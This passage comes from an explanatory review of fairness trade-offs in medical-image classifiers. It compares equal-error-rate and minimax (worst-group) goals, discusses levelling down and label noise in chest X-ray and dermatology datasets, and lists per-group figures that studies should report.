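Zietlow and colleagues trace the problem to the way large networks learn. They divide each group's error into label noise $N$, systematic error $B$ and variance $V$, the error that depends on which examples happened to be in the training set. The gap between groups $A$ and $B$ is then

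$$\left|(N_A+B_A+V_A)-(N_B+B_B+V_B)\right|$$

A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly, so its systematic error is close to zero. If each image also has a single, undisputed label, noise is zero, and the gap between the groups is the difference in their variance, $|V_A-V_B|$. A fairness term computed on the training images then has almost no gap to correct, and it may narrow the gap on new images only by disrupting training. More varied images of the weaker group reduce that group's variance directly, which favors using a balanced set of images that the network has not seen.

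The gap can also shrink while accuracy improves for the worst-served group. Zietlow and colleagues treated each combination of sex and attribute as a separate group and generated images for the weakest one. Its accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, and the gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points. Overall accuracy dropped by 1.6 points.

The other study, *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022), compared nine methods on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. None did better for the worst-served group than simply showing the smaller groups more often during training. Three methods penalized unequal error rates. A large enough penalty closed the gaps in sensitivity and specificity, but the AUC fell and predicted risks matched actual frequencies less well. Whenever a group's sensitivity rose, its specificity fell.

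However, levelling down is not inevitable on chest X-rays. In Yang and colleagues' study of six collections, some models closed a large age gap at the home hospital while keeping a similar AUC.

Zhang and colleagues also warn that some gaps should not be corrected. A radiologist on their team checked 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that software had labelled "no finding" and agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. The labels were least reliable for patients over 80, the group on which the classifiers also seemed to perform worst. Forcing equal error rates could therefore fit the model to wrong labels.

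### The case for equal error rates

One side of the dispute treats equal error rates as a goal in themselves, because a patient's chance of a missed cancer should not depend on skin tone or sex. On this view, unequal treatment is wrong even if nobody could do better for the worse-served group. The argument is especially strong when patients compete for something scarce. *MEDFAIR* (2022), a comparison of fairness methods for medical images, gives the example of intensive-care beds, where giving a bed to one patient can deny it to another.

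Comparing only AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients within each group, can also hide harm because patients are affected by the errors made at the cut-off. Lotfinia and colleagues' chest X-ray classifiers showed no significant racial differences in AUC, yet many gave some groups more false alarms.

Equalizing error rates across groups may also reduce overall performance only slightly. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) describes a fairness term aimed at the groups with the most unequal error rates. On two datasets, it achieved the most equal error rates of the methods compared and lowered overall AUC by only 0.006 and 0.007. A rival method lowered it by 0.061. Because these figures are for overall AUC, they do not show which patients were affected.

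### The case for the best result for the worst-served group

The other side wants the model whose worst group does as well as possible, known as minimax or max-min fairness. If $\epsilon_g(h)$ is the error of model $h$ in group $g$, the best model is

$$h^*=\arg\min_h\ \max_g\ \epsilon_g(h)$$

*MEDFAIR* suggests that minimax fairness may suit diagnosis better than equality, because finding a melanoma in one patient does not take a diagnosis away from another. Zhang and colleagues add that engineers can always turn a minimax model into an equal one by making it worse for the better-served groups, while the reverse is much harder.

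Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead. A minimum sensitivity of 80% would rule out every row of the opening table except the one where sensitivity for darker skin rises to 80%. They consider a gap a useful warning that a model may be harming someone, but they reject using gaps to choose between models. They argue that levelling down makes sense only to a strict egalitarian, who values equality even when it benefits nobody.

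Equal rates can even harm the group they are meant to protect. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a hypothetical treatment that helps patients who avoid side effects and harms the rest. If two groups have different risks, treating them at equal rates means treating some minority patients who are more likely to be harmed than helped. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), an economic analysis, finds that a rule requiring equal accuracy can harm disadvantaged patients even if the groups differ only in how much it costs to improve the model for them. The rule can distort doctors' decisions about when to use the model, because they also want to be paid for using it.

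Minimax measures can also mislead. A model that flags everyone has perfect sensitivity in every group, and one that flags nobody has high accuracy in every group if the disease is rare. The PAD-UFES-20 model that missed nearly every cancer, for example, would have an accuracy of about 0.96 for both sexes. Worst-group accuracy reveals this failure only if diseased and healthy patients count as separate groups.

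Some groups may also be harder to diagnose than others. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) measures how much of the possible improvement each group has received. Suppose a simple baseline is wrong for 40% of patients in each of two groups, and the best possible model would be wrong for 10% in the first and 30% in the second. A classifier with error rates of 25% and 32% has achieved half the possible improvement in the first group and 80% in the second. The first group still has more to gain, even though its error rate is lower. Nobody knows the best possible error rate for a real group, so engineers would have to estimate it.

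### Attempts to combine the two goals

Several recent papers try to improve fairness without levelling down. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) considers only models that cannot be improved for one group without making another worse off, then picks the one that scores best on a chosen fairness measure. This rules out needless losses but still allows one group to lose so that another can gain. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) has the stricter goal of leaving no group worse off than before. On HAM10000, where the AUC differed by up to 13% between younger and older patients, the paper reports a fairer result without harm to either group.

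Whether researchers notice a loss can depend on the measure they choose. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compared six strategies across 15 findings in the NIH collection. The AUC of the worst-served group differed significantly between strategies (p = 5 × 10⁻²⁷), but the spread of AUC between groups did not (p = 0.32). *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026), which tested models on DDI and CheXpert, uses a joint criterion. It rejects one model with a gap near zero because part of the improvement came from worse results for the group the original model had served best.

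### Figures that distinguish the two outcomes

A study should give these figures for the source model and the corrected model, on the same test patients:

1. The number of diseased and healthy patients in each group, with the sensitivity and specificity for each.
2. The AUC within each group, as well as overall.
3. The sensitivity in each group at a fixed specificity, such as 90%.
4. How well predicted risks match actual frequencies in each group.
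5. The margin of error on each change, which matters most when a group has few cancers.

The first set of figures shows which group gained and which lost. If the gap narrows only because sensitivity falls in the better-served group, the correction has not helped the worse-served group. The third set shows whether diagnosis improved or only the cut-off moved, since a model can find more cancers in the worse-served group by flagging more patients in that group.

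Xue and colleagues report accuracy, AUC and EOdds, while Yan and colleagues report AUC, SPD and EOdds. Neither study gives sensitivity and specificity by group, so a reader cannot tell how many more cancers on darker skin the corrected models would find. The researchers could calculate these figures from the predictions they already have.
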